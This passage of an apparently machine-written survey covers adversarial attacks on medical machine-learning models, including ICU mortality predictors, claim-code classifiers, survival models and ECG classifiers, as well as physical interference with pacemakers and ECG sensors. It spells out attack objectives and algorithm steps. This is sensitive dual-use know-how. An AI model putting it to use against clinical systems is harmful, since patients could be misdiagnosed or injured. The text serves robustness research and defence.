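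Gaps in a record are informative because doctors tend to order more tests for patients who worry them. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), observation patterns helped predict deaths, but less consistently across settings than the measurements themselves. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, tampered with a model's training data so that a chosen pattern of missing values later made the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The attacks below change only the patient's record, not the training data.

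### Changing a few entries in a grid

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. They used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Each record covers 19 measurements (six vital signs and 13 laboratory results) over 48 hours, or 912 entries. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes the hours in order and carries information forward from each to the next.

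They wanted an attack that changes few entries, because many small changes at once could add up to a disease the patient never had. Their method looks for an altered record X̃ that minimises

max(z_old − z_new, 0) + λ Σ|X̃ − X|.

Here X is the original record, z_old is the model's score for its original prediction and z_new is its score for the opposite prediction. The first term falls to zero once z_new reaches z_old. The second adds up the sizes of all the changes. In each round, the program takes a gradient step and then shrinks every change by λ, setting any change smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.01, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and a change of 0.008 becomes 0. The program repeats the attack with different values of λ and keeps the altered record with the best balance between the largest change and the number of entries changed.

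For more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive, the attack changed the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the entries (27 of 912). No entry moved by more than 15% of its range in the data. Changing predictions from death to survival was harder. One likely reason is that the model already raised many false alarms. Of the patients it predicted would die, 59% survived.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not strictly constrain the attack. This is a serious omission because they filled the gaps in each patient's record with the average of that patient's own readings. Falsifying a real reading would therefore also shift the filled-in values, but the attack can change any single hour on its own, including hours when nobody took a measurement.

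They mainly wanted to find the entries to which a prediction is most sensitive. For each measurement and hour, they multiplied the largest change made in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that entry, then added the results across hours. One unusual patient can therefore raise the score considerably. Sodium, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate ranked highest for turning a predicted survival into a death. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, ranked highest for turning a predicted death into a survival, followed by sodium and lactate. Most changes fell in the last few hours before the prediction.

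The researchers suggest that doctors could use these scores to decide which tests to repeat and how often. A high score means the prediction depends heavily on a value, which is a reason to measure that value accurately. It doesn't mean that the value is likely to be wrong, or that the model shouldn't depend on it.

### Swapping diagnosis codes

An attacker can't raise a diagnosis code by 5%, so attacks on codes have to add, remove or replace whole diagnoses. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, also made their attack black-box, because companies often offer such models only as an online service. It uses only the predicted risk and works as follows:

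1. It estimates how much each visit matters by comparing the model's score with and without that visit, and does the same for each code.
2. It turns these estimates into probabilities and uses them to draw a visit, then a code within it.
3. It tries up to ten other codes from the same medical category in that position and keeps the one that changes the score most.
4. It uses the size of that change as a reward, which makes it more likely to draw productive positions in later attempts.

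Ye and colleagues tested three neural networks on predicting heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from insurance claims. The attacker could replace at most five codes, all within 20 visits. The table gives the percentage of all test patients whose correct prediction the attack made wrong. Patients the model had already misclassified count as failed attacks, so the rates among correctly classified patients are higher.

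| Model or attack | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.05 | 21.89 | 26.83 |
| Retain | 8.98 | 8.84 | 14.68 |
| SAnD | 3.46 | 12.93 | 4.40 |
| Average of the three | 11.83 | 14.55 | 15.30 |
| Average for PWWS | 10.52 | 14.33 | 14.91 |
| Average for random swaps | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

PWWS, an attack that replaces words in text with synonyms, did almost as well after the researchers adapted it to codes. The tight limits also lower the success rates. With 15 replacements instead of five, MedAttacker's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure rose from 23.05% to 30.52%.

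In one case permitted by the rule about categories, MedAttacker lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33 with three swaps. It replaced lower back pain with a neck disorder, one chronic lung disease with another, and alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission. The next two visits still recorded alcohol abuse, so the altered record describes a patient who went into remission and then relapsed, which is possible but is a different history. Ye and colleagues argue that such records still look reasonable to people, but they did not ask any clinicians.

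### Limiting the swaps with an ontology

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam et al., 2024) sets stricter conditions on which codes can replace each other. It uses medical ontologies, which arrange diagnoses and drugs in a tree so that related codes share a parent. A candidate code must share a parent with the original code and also appear in at least 75% of the cases in which the original appears. The second condition excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which share a parent but almost never occur in the same patient. However, this condition suits additions better than replacements, since a code that usually accompanies another is not necessarily a substitute for it.

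A further check applies to the whole history. A neural network turns the original and altered histories into lists of numbers, and their cosine similarity must stay at or above 0.90. The attack scores each possible addition or removal by

h = ΔF · exp(λs),

where ΔF is the change in the model's output and s is the similarity to the original. It then works down the list from the highest score. When it comes to a removal, it also tries replacing the code. It keeps a change that moves the output in the desired direction, and stops when it reaches its target or can't continue without breaking the similarity limit.

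The researchers attacked survival models, which estimate how long a patient has before an event, in this case acute kidney injury. Hospitals could use these models to rank patients by urgency. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model orders correctly, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The attack used the records of all 3,549 patients in a test set.

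| Model | No attack | Random changes | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

An attacker would need unusual knowledge and access to produce these near-total reversals. The strategy shortens the predicted time for the 2,984 patients with no recorded kidney injury and lengthens it for many of the 565 who had one, so the attacker must know which group each patient is in and be able to edit everyone's records. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest an attacker might know which patients are urgent from doctors' early assessments.

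The similarity limit also allows more change than it appears to. In the worked example, the attack made 11 changes to the record of a patient with 44 codes, and the similarity was still 0.96. The network that measures similarity was trained on a survival task, so the check on one model depends on another model's learned measure of patient similarity.

SurvAttack added a heart attack diagnosis in 12.4% of attacks, more often than any other diagnosis. The researchers point out that people who have a heart attack are 2.6 times as likely to develop acute kidney injury, and they treat the additions as insight into how the models decide. But a model would be right to predict kidney injury sooner for a patient who really had a heart attack, so the changed prediction may not be an error.

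### Written rules on intensive-care data

Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA on the WiDS data, which summarise 91,713 intensive-care stays in 186 features. The altered records had to satisfy 30 linear rules. Such a rule can require that a patient's lowest reading of the day not exceed the highest. The researchers attacked only the records of patients who died and whose deaths the model had predicted. The table gives the percentage of deaths each model still predicted after the attack.

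| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAA after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65.1 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 58.4 |

TabNet's accuracy collapsed under attack, while RLN lost less than a quarter of its correct predictions. CAPGD, the gradient attack, outperformed MOEVA, the genetic search, against every model, the opposite of the botnet results. Adversarial training helped TabNet most, but it also raised the share of deaths that TabNet correctly predicted on unaltered records to 98.4%, which probably means that the model now flags many more patients who would survive.

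RLN's resistance depends on how far the attacker may move a record. It still predicted 60.9% of deaths at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, 41.5% at a budget of 1 and 2.2% at 5. In image research, a larger budget makes the test harder until the picture visibly changes. A reader can't see such a change in a table of blood results, and the 30 rules don't detect it, because a much healthier patient's record also satisfies them. Some of the records altered at a budget of 5 may therefore describe patients who would have lived.

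### Is the model wrong, or only the record?

Falsifying a test result, like lying about a job on a loan application, changes the record but not the person. Suppose two patients have identical records showing a normal creatinine level, but one has failing kidneys and a falsified result. A model that correctly predicts survival for the healthy patient will predict the same for the other, and that mistake could be fatal. No model could avoid it without more information, so the harm comes from the falsified record rather than a flaw in the model.

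All four studies simulate this kind of falsification. They alter real patients' data and keep the outcomes that the hospital or insurer recorded, so their success rates measure how often a false record would mislead the model about the real patient. The studies assume that someone could insert the false values, but none of them demonstrates this in a working hospital system. They also do not establish that the original outcome would still be correct if the new values were genuine, which would be necessary to show that the model had misread the record.

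The assumption suits some settings better than others. Sun and colleagues discuss measurement errors, which change the record but not the patient. The insurance claims in MedAttacker could plausibly be falsified on purpose. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives fraudulent claims as an example of the economic motive for attacking medical models.

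Some of the results suggest faults in the models. For one patient in the study by Sun and colleagues, the attack changed the prediction from survival to death partly by lowering creatinine. Lower creatinine usually means healthier kidneys, so it should not have pushed the prediction toward death. But the attack also raised carbon dioxide, which can be a sign of failing lungs.

Transfer tests give broader evidence. Djilani and colleagues tested other models on the WiDS records that CAA had altered to mislead TabNet. RLN still predicted 76.0% of the deaths, against 77.5% on the original records, and STG predicted 77.0%, against 77.6%. If the alterations had turned dying patients into likely survivors, these models should have changed their predictions too. However, the models were trained on the same data and could make the same mistakes, and a random forest did fall from 49.3% to 11.9%. Even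 so, the results suggest that most of the deaths TabNet newly missed were its own errors rather than the result of real changes in the patients' likely outcomes.

Another approach is to change only values that should not matter. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests models that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It adds random noise to creatinine alone and measures how much the recommended treatment changes. It leaves blood pressure untouched because a sound model should respond to it. It is hard to choose a value that is truly irrelevant. Doctors use creatinine, for example, in a standard score of organ failure in sepsis, and it was the most influential measurement in one direction of Sun and colleagues' attack.

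A model can also fail by not responding to a dangerous change. Pias and colleagues worked with doctors to create test patients who were in real danger, and found that models predicting death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. According to TechTarget, the models raised no alert for dangerously slow breathing or low blood sugar. A model that ignores blood sugar is unaffected by false blood-sugar readings, so it can score high on robustness and still have a dangerous defect.

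This matters more as testing becomes automatic. Eniolade had AI agents audit clinical models, including one that predicts deaths in intensive care, and two of the three agents completed all 18 of their audits correctly. Part of the audit score depends on how well a model still ranks patients after an FGSM attack, but this measure can't distinguish a model that resists false readings from one that fails to respond to real ones.

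Pias and colleagues also asked medical experts to estimate the risk for some of their test patients. Attack studies could do the same with pairs of original and altered records, without telling the doctors which was which. If the doctors' estimates stayed the same while the model's prediction flipped, that would be good reason to think the model was wrong.

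## Heart-rhythm classifiers: smooth changes to an ECG

Doctors diagnose heart rhythms from the ECG itself, so researchers can show a cardiologist an altered trace and ask whether the diagnosis has changed. Altered blood results are harder to check, because no one can tell from a table of them whether the patient would still have died.

A healthy heartbeat has three parts on an ECG (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024, *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*). The P wave appears when the atria, the heart's upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex, a tall spike, appears when the ventricles, the lower chambers, activate. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover. Doctors judge the rhythm from the shapes of these waves and from the R-R interval, the time from one spike to the next. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire too fast and irregularly, so the P waves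 disappear and the R-R intervals become uneven.

A neural network receives only a list of voltages, 9,000 for a 30-second recording with 300 samples per second. Its early layers slide short filters along the list to pick out small patterns, later layers combine these into longer ones, and the last layer gives each rhythm a probability. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics*, a systematic review, describes a network that diagnosed 80% of 828 new ECGs correctly, against an average of 75% for experienced physicians. But training rewards correct answers whatever patterns they come from, so a network may rely on details that no doctor uses.

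Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, suggest two possible attackers: a cardiologist who wants to deceive an insurer's automatic checks, and a hacker who alters recordings on their way to an online diagnosis service. If either sent another patient's ECG, a system could detect the swap by comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings, because ECGs differ between people almost as fingerprints do. A small perturbation avoids this because the ECG is still recognisable as the patient's.

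### Smoothing the perturbation during the attack

Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that classifies single-lead ECGs as normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. They used 8,528 public recordings, each between nine seconds and about a minute long, and kept 10% for testing. The network classified 88% of the test recordings correctly.

Filtering a finished PGD perturbation would remove its unrealistic square waves, but it could also remove the part that misleads the network. Han and colleagues instead made smoothing part of the attack. They optimised a hidden perturbation θ, which reaches the trace only after averaging:

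x_adv(θ) = x + (1/m) Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ).

Here ⊛ stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of s weights that add up to 1. A larger σ spreads the weight more evenly. The m = 5 kernels had sizes of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and σ values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At 300 samples per second, the widest covers about 63 milliseconds.

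The attack runs as follows:

1. It runs ordinary PGD on the trace for 20 rounds, with a budget of 10 and a step of 1, and uses the resulting perturbation as the starting θ.
2. It smooths θ with each of the five kernels, averages the five results and adds the average to the original trace.
3. It computes how the network's loss changes with each entry of θ, moves each entry by 1 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it to between −10 and 10.
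4. It repeats the second and third steps for 40 rounds.

The smallest kernel has weights of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. If θ jumps from −10 to 10 between two samples, the kernel turns the jump into a gradual rise: −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10. If θ alternates between −10 and 10 at every sample, the kernel shrinks the alternation to about ±0.2. Rapid oscillation therefore gains the attacker almost nothing, and the gradient moves θ towards slower changes, which the averaging reduces less. Because the weights add up to 1, the smoothed perturbation also stays within the budget, which Jia and Liao give as 10 microvolts, or 0.01 millivolts.

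For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack's target label was "normal", because a missed case can leave a patient at higher risk of a stroke. For the other classes, any wrong label counted as a success. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

### What the doctors could see

Han and colleagues asked two specialists, one in general medicine and one in the heart's electrical activity, to examine 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, the specialists judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. This is good evidence that the alterations did not change the correct label. However, seeing both traces together may have encouraged the doctors to answer "same", and they did not have to name the rhythm.

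In another test, the doctors tried to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with PGD and 62% with the smooth attack. Guessing would give about 50%, so a reader who saw the difference in 24% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 62%. To score 95%, a reader would have to see the difference in 90% of the pairs.

The smooth examples were much harder to detect, but the result does not support the paper's claim that they are indistinguishable from the originals. The electrophysiologist scored 65%, and someone guessing would do at least that well only about 0.2% of the time. The other specialist scored 59%, which is closer to chance. Detection would probably be harder in a clinic, where a doctor has no original for comparison and no reason to suspect tampering.

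Han and colleagues also tested how precisely an attacker has to reproduce the perturbation. They made 1,000 versions of one altered trace by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, noise could still produce a misclassified version for 87.6% of the altered traces. Misleading inputs therefore fill whole regions around a recording. These tests started from successful attacks, so they don't show how often natural noise alone would mislead the network.

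The researchers suggest that such changes don't mislead people because people rely on coarse features, such as the R-R interval and the shape of the P wave, which small perturbations barely affect. Networks can be affected even without an attack. *ECGGuard* (2026), which adds hidden watermarks to ECGs, warns that a watermark with very little distortion can still alter the features a network uses to make predictions.

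### Penalising roughness

Chen and colleagues used the same 8,528 recordings but a different network, a 34-layer one. ECGadv has no fixed smoothing kernels. It looks for the altered trace that minimises

D(δ) + c · max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, 0),

where δ is the perturbation, D measures how noticeable it is, and c sets the balance. The second term falls to zero once the target class leads. For D, they used the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples of the perturbation:

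D(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁).

The table shows how this measure ranks two short perturbations.

| Perturbation | Differences | Roughness D | Squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.0089 | 0.02 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |

Minimising the L2 norm favours the jagged perturbation, while ECGadv favours the ramp. Any straight ramp has a roughness of zero, however steep, although the paper states that a roughness of zero means the perturbation is constant. A slow ramp is fairly realistic, because real ECGs drift too. But the measure does not limit the perturbation's size, so the researchers also tested a version that adds 0.01 times the squared L2 norm.

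They had considered dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves while allowing for shifts in time. Each round of the attack took 12.28 seconds with a differentiable version of this method, compared with 0.05 seconds with the roughness measure.

ECGadv tried to turn each recording into each of the other three classes, and it succeeded in all but one of about 3,900 attempts (the paper gives 99.9%). Han and colleagues' attack succeeded 74% of the time, but it limited the perturbation to a fixed size, whereas ECGadv can keep enlarging the perturbation until it works. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that ECGadv is a stronger method. Minimising the L2 norm also succeeded at least 95% of the time for every pair of classes, so smoothness mainly affected how the result looked.

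The researchers showed 57 crowd workers sets of an original trace and two altered versions, one from the smooth attack and one from the L2 attack, and asked which looked closer to the original. Five people judged each set, and the majority chose the smooth version in 81.34% of the comparisons. The test did not measure whether people would notice that a trace had been altered.

Three cardiologists also diagnosed 12 original and 36 altered traces in random order. This is a stricter test of the label than Han and colleagues' pairs, because the doctors had to name the rhythm in each trace separately. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including the 12 with jagged L2 perturbations, so a change can look unnatural and still leave the rhythm clear. The cardiologists noticed some of the perturbations but thought the instrument might have caused them. With only 12 examples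 of each version of the attack, the test could still have missed a fairly common change of label.

### One perturbation for many patients

Both attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording. Jia and Liao's SCAR attack instead computes one universal perturbation and adds it to every patient's ECG. They found that a limit of 10 microvolts was too tight for this because heartbeats vary so much between patients. SCAR's limits are 100 and 200 microvolts.

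In each round, the attack computes the gradient over many patients' recordings, filters out its high-frequency components and smooths the rest. It then scales the result to a fixed length, adds a small step in that direction to the shared perturbation and clips the perturbation on each lead to that lead's limit. To test whether smoothing during the attack matters, Jia and Liao compared SCAR with a universal version of DeepFool under the same limits, filtering DeepFool's perturbation only at the end. The table gives success rates in percent.

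| Network and data | DeepFool, filtered at the end | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network used to build the attack, PTB-XL | 80.27 | 82.46 |
| ResNet, PTB-XL | 16.60 | 58.09 |
| Convolution–transformer hybrid, PTB-XL | 34.78 | 30.95 |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 | 25.26 | 29.20 |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing | 31.12 | 35.38 |

SCAR did much better than DeepFool on only one network, and slightly worse on the hybrid. Late filtering barely weakened the attack on the network used to build it, unlike late repair of the loan records. A perturbation that must work on many patients may already be fairly smooth, because details that suit one patient tend to cancel out. DeepFool and SCAR also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the filter is applied.

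SCAR causes many false diagnoses of heart attack. Jia and Liao's explanation is that it mimics ST elevation, a rise in the part of the trace between the QRS complex and the T wave. However, the perturbation has the same shape at the same moments in every recording, while patients' hearts beat at different times and rates. The paper describes no step that aligns the perturbation with the heartbeats. A bump that raises the ST segment in one patient could fall on a P wave in another, so the explanation may hold for only some of the successful attacks.

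### Changes in a learned code

Another way to keep a trace realistic is to change its latent code in an autoencoder, as in the latent-space attack on phishing records. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) does this with children's ECGs. Its classifier predicts whether the heart's main pumping chamber is weak, which usually takes an ultrasound scan to measure, rather than labeling rhythms.

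PGD changes each number in the code by up to 0.5. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus a second term, which is meant to keep the new trace close to the original. As printed, that term is the similarity between the two traces, so subtracting it would reward the attack for making them less alike. The term was probably meant to be a distance.

The researchers wanted realistic training variations to help hospitals with few recordings. They trained models on a tenth of their 124,265 training ECGs and paid particular attention to children with pacemakers. For the most severe weakness, an ordinary model ranked a random affected child above a random unaffected one 59% of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 67% with changes to the code, but only to 63% with changes to the raw signal. A model trained on all the data reached 69%.

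Changes to the code were thus more useful for training, which is indirect evidence that they are more realistic. But Yang and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeded or whether doctors found the altered traces believable. Even a cardiologist might not be able to tell from an altered trace whether its label was still correct, because the true label comes from the ultrasound scan.

### When the trace shows another heartbeat

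The doctors' answers support the claim that the two small attacks leave the diagnosis unchanged. A rhythm depends largely on when the beats occur, and a slight, smooth change to the voltage barely changes their timing. But a heart attack diagnosis can depend on the height of the ST segment, which SCAR reportedly raises.

Jia and Liao report that cardiologists confirmed that changes below 0.2 millivolts in the chest leads are consistent with plausible disease. They don't give the number of cardiologists or their individual judgements. The cardiologists' assessment suggests that the changes are plausible, but also that they alter the ECG's meaning. The harm may therefore come from the forged file, as with a falsified blood test, rather than from the classifier misreading it.

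In the transfer tests, the hybrid network's classification changed for only 31% of recordings. If SCAR added unmistakable signs of a heart attack to every trace, other competent models should usually detect them. Either the forged signs are often weak or the hybrid network tends to miss them.

*ExECG* (2026), a toolkit for explaining ECG models, uses the same kind of search to find waveform changes that should alter the diagnosis, so that a user can see what the model responds to. In one example, these changes raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712, but the altered trace also had irregularities that atrial fibrillation does not account for. The model's output alone therefore can't establish whether a change is a medical sign or merely fools the model.

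Doctors can settle this question if they don't know what the software was supposed to do. *ECG-RSI* (2026), which edits chosen features of an ECG, used such a test. Two physicians independently reviewed 240 examples, first assessing the waveforms without seeing the intended labels, then comparing the traces before and after editing. The edits scored 0.82 for achieving the intended change and 0.79 for preserving the other features, so even purposeful edits often had side effects. Doctors could review SCAR's traces in a similar way.

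An attacker can also leave every waveform unchanged, which avoids the question of whether an altered one is realistic. *ConformalShift* (2026) targets ECG monitors that keep adjusting their confidence limits as delayed feedback arrives. It changes only the order of genuine earlier events, which can suppress the monitor's response to a later ventricular event. The labels stay correct because the heartbeats are the same.

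### Defences and the attacks used to test them

Han and colleagues warned that training a model on attacked ECGs would protect it only against the kind of attack used in training. Jia and Liao's results support this for training on SCAR's examples, but not for training on PGD's. The SCAR-trained model was right only 2.98% of the time under PGD, slightly below the 4.1% of an undefended model, while the PGD-trained model was right 90.2% of the time under SCAR.

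That 90.2% is a good result only if SCAR leaves the correct label unchanged. A model that ignores a forged ST elevation may also ignore a real one, and the paper doesn't report how many real heart attacks the defended models detect. Jia and Liao recommend training on both attacks and argue that the model then learns to distinguish disease from forgery, but it can't do that from the trace alone if the two have the same shape.

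A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models (2025)* describes a thorough evaluation showing that researchers had overestimated the strength of image defences that use generative models to clean the input.

Wiedeman and Wang did adapt their attacks. They combined three networks into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. Networks trained on the same data often share weaknesses, so the researchers added a penalty whenever one network's internal features were a linear function of another's. They call this decorrelation. In some versions, they also gave the networks different frequency bands of the signal. Their smooth attack changed target each round, so it worked against all three networks. The table gives accuracy in percent at different budgets. Han and colleagues used a budget of 10.

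| Ensemble | No attack | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 68.5 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Decorrelated, different frequency bands | 85.6 | 67.1 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 | 17.2 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 77.4 | 62.4 | 29.0 |

Decorrelation alone made little difference to accuracy, while adversarial training helped a lot. Even the ordinary ensemble lost far fewer correct answers at a budget of 10 than Han and colleagues' single network did. Wiedeman and Wang conclude that several networks are harder to fool than one. But their attack ran for only 20 rounds shared among three networks, while Han and colleagues ran 20 rounds of PGD and 40 of smoothing against one, so a weaker attack may explain part of the difference.

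The frequency bands were more useful for flagging wrong answers. The ensemble measures its uncertainty by how much its networks disagree, and a hospital could send uncertain cases to a doctor. At a budget of 50, the ensemble with both decorrelation and frequency bands marked 66.8% of its wrong answers as uncertain, averaged over all uncertainty thresholds, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary ensemble. The attack was designed only to make the networks wrong, so an attacker who also pushed all three towards the same wrong rhythm might avoid being flagged.

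Adversarial training was also much more costly on 12-lead ECGs, where it cut accuracy without an attack from 80.3% to 58.4%.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, tried to limit how far a perturbation can move a network's output. The last layers of their network, CASLCNet, consist of units that compute

u(x) = maxⱼ |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b,

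where w and b are learned. If no entry of x changes by more than 0.1, u can't change by more than 0.1 either. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz, and a stack of these layers keeps the property. However, the limit covers only the last layers. The ordinary convolutional layers before them can turn a tiny change in the ECG into a large change in x, so there is no guarantee for the trace itself. CASLCNet also suppresses internal features that attacks tend to activate, and it uses adversarial training.

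The paper's headline scores under PGD are 91.03% on MIT-BIH, a set of single heartbeats, and 83.01% on the 12-lead CPSC2018 recordings. These scores don't match the paper's definition, which is accuracy without an attack multiplied by average accuracy under attack. On MIT-BIH, neither accuracy exceeds 92.44%, so their product can't exceed 85.5%. The results at individual attack budgets are clearer. PGD reduced accuracy on MIT-BIH to 85.26% at a budget of 0.1 and to 23.24% at 0.3.

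On CPSC2018, the main attacks evidently missed weaknesses in the classifier. With a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy unchanged at 84.89%, while MI-FGSM, a related method with momentum, cut it to 61.33% with the same budget and number of rounds. Under the smooth attack, accuracy rose to 86.44% at the largest budget, another sign of a weak attack. The attacks may have failed because each unit in the last layers responds only to its largest difference, so most features give the attacker no gradient to follow. The researchers used only standard attacks and did not design one to overcome this.

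The most recent of these defences uses ideas from causal inference. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) assume that an ECG combines signs of disease with irrelevant background. A mask marks out the P, QRS and T waves, which one encoder summarises while another summarises the rest. Training penalises overlap between the two summaries. The disease summary should stay the same when the program swaps in another recording's background, and also after a single-step attack. The table gives F1 scores on PTB-XL. An F1 score combines the share of a model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

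| Defence | No attack | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the input | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, which removes noise | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Removing noise made the model more vulnerable than it was with no defence. CPR recovered more than a third of the lost score, while training on the attack used in the test recovered about two thirds.

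CPR matches randomised smoothing only in its score under one attack, although the paper describes it as matching that method's "certified robustness". In randomised smoothing, a model classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change that answer. CPR is faster because it needs only one pass through the network, but it has no such guarantee. Its proof uses a simplified linear encoder and covers only perturbations that lie entirely outside the P, QRS and T waves. The paper describes no attack designed for CPR, such as one that confines the perturbation to those waves.

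## Injecting signals into ECG and muscle sensors

The ECG attacks described so far all change a stored recording, so the attacker can see the whole trace before setting each voltage exactly. Someone who interferes with the sensor has to choose the added signal before the heartbeat occurs. In ECGadv, Chen and colleagues gave two reasons to attack the sensor anyway: the attacker may have no access to the file, or may not want to leave evidence of editing it.

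Encryption doesn't stop such an attack because, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, cryptography can protect data once they are digital but cannot authenticate the measurement itself. An injected signal, like a falsified blood test, changes the reading but not the patient, so the correct diagnosis stays the same.

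### Interference with heart implants

Researchers showed that interference could corrupt cardiac sensing before anyone combined it with adversarial examples. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) directed electromagnetic interference at pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. In open air, false signals sent from one to two metres away could stop a device from pacing or make it deliver a shock. With the devices and their leads in salt water, which is closer to conditions inside the body, the range fell to under five centimetres.

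These attacks used a false signal strong enough to drown out the real one. An adversarial perturbation leaves most of the real signal in place, so it has to reach the classifier in roughly the right shape to work. Chen and colleagues wanted to test this physically but lacked the equipment, so they simulated timing errors and filtering in software.

### Designing a pulse for an unknown heartbeat

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) carried out the test on a live ECG in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. They targeted a neural network that sorts heartbeats into five classes and classified 93.4% of test beats correctly. They designed two short pulses, which they called "adversarial beats". One was meant to make any heartbeat look like a supraventricular beat, an early beat that starts above the ventricles, and the other to make it look like a ventricular beat, which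 starts in the ventricles.

The design had to deal with four physical constraints:

- *The heartbeat is not known in advance.* The attacker can't compute a new perturbation for each recording while the heart is still beating, so one pulse has to work on any beat.
- *Timing is imprecise.* The attacker can't place the pulse at an exact point in the beat, so it has to work wherever it lands. It also has to be short, because the heart rate or the patient's position may change during a long one.
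- *Filters remove some frequencies.* An ECG system filters out drift and electrical noise before classification, along with any part of the pulse at the same frequencies.
- *A large pulse counts as a heartbeat.* Software divides the trace into beats by looking for tall spikes. If it mistakes the pulse for a spike, it cuts the trace in the wrong places and the classifier receives different segments from those the attacker planned for.

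The first three constraints appear in the objective. The attacker looks for the pulse a that maximises

E[log P(t | b + T(a, s))] − λ Σ |M(f) · F(f, a)|.

Here b is a heartbeat drawn at random from the training data, s is a random shift in time, and T(a, s) is the pulse after that shift. P is the probability that the network assigns to the target class t. E is the average over all heartbeats and shifts, which covers the first two constraints. In the second term, F(f, a) is the strength of frequency f in the pulse, and M(f) is 1 if the filter removes that frequency and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore penalises only the parts of the pulse that never reach the classifier, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

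Suppose a pulse can land in five positions. One design gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in one position and 0.1 in the other four. A second design gives it 0.6 in all five. The average logarithm is −1.86 for the first design and −0.51 for the second, so the attack uses the second, even though the first reaches the highest probability in any one position.

This averaging is called expectation over transformation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that researchers developed it for images because early adversarial images tended to lose their effect when rotated or shifted. The method suits any attack that must still work after a camera or sensor captures it.

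The fourth constraint limits the pulse's height. The program starts with a high limit, lowers it in steps and redesigns the pulse each time. It stops when lowering the limit further would bring the success rate below a chosen threshold. On a scale where each heartbeat runs from 0 to 1, the supraventricular pulse ended at a height of 0.19 and the ventricular pulse at 0.40.

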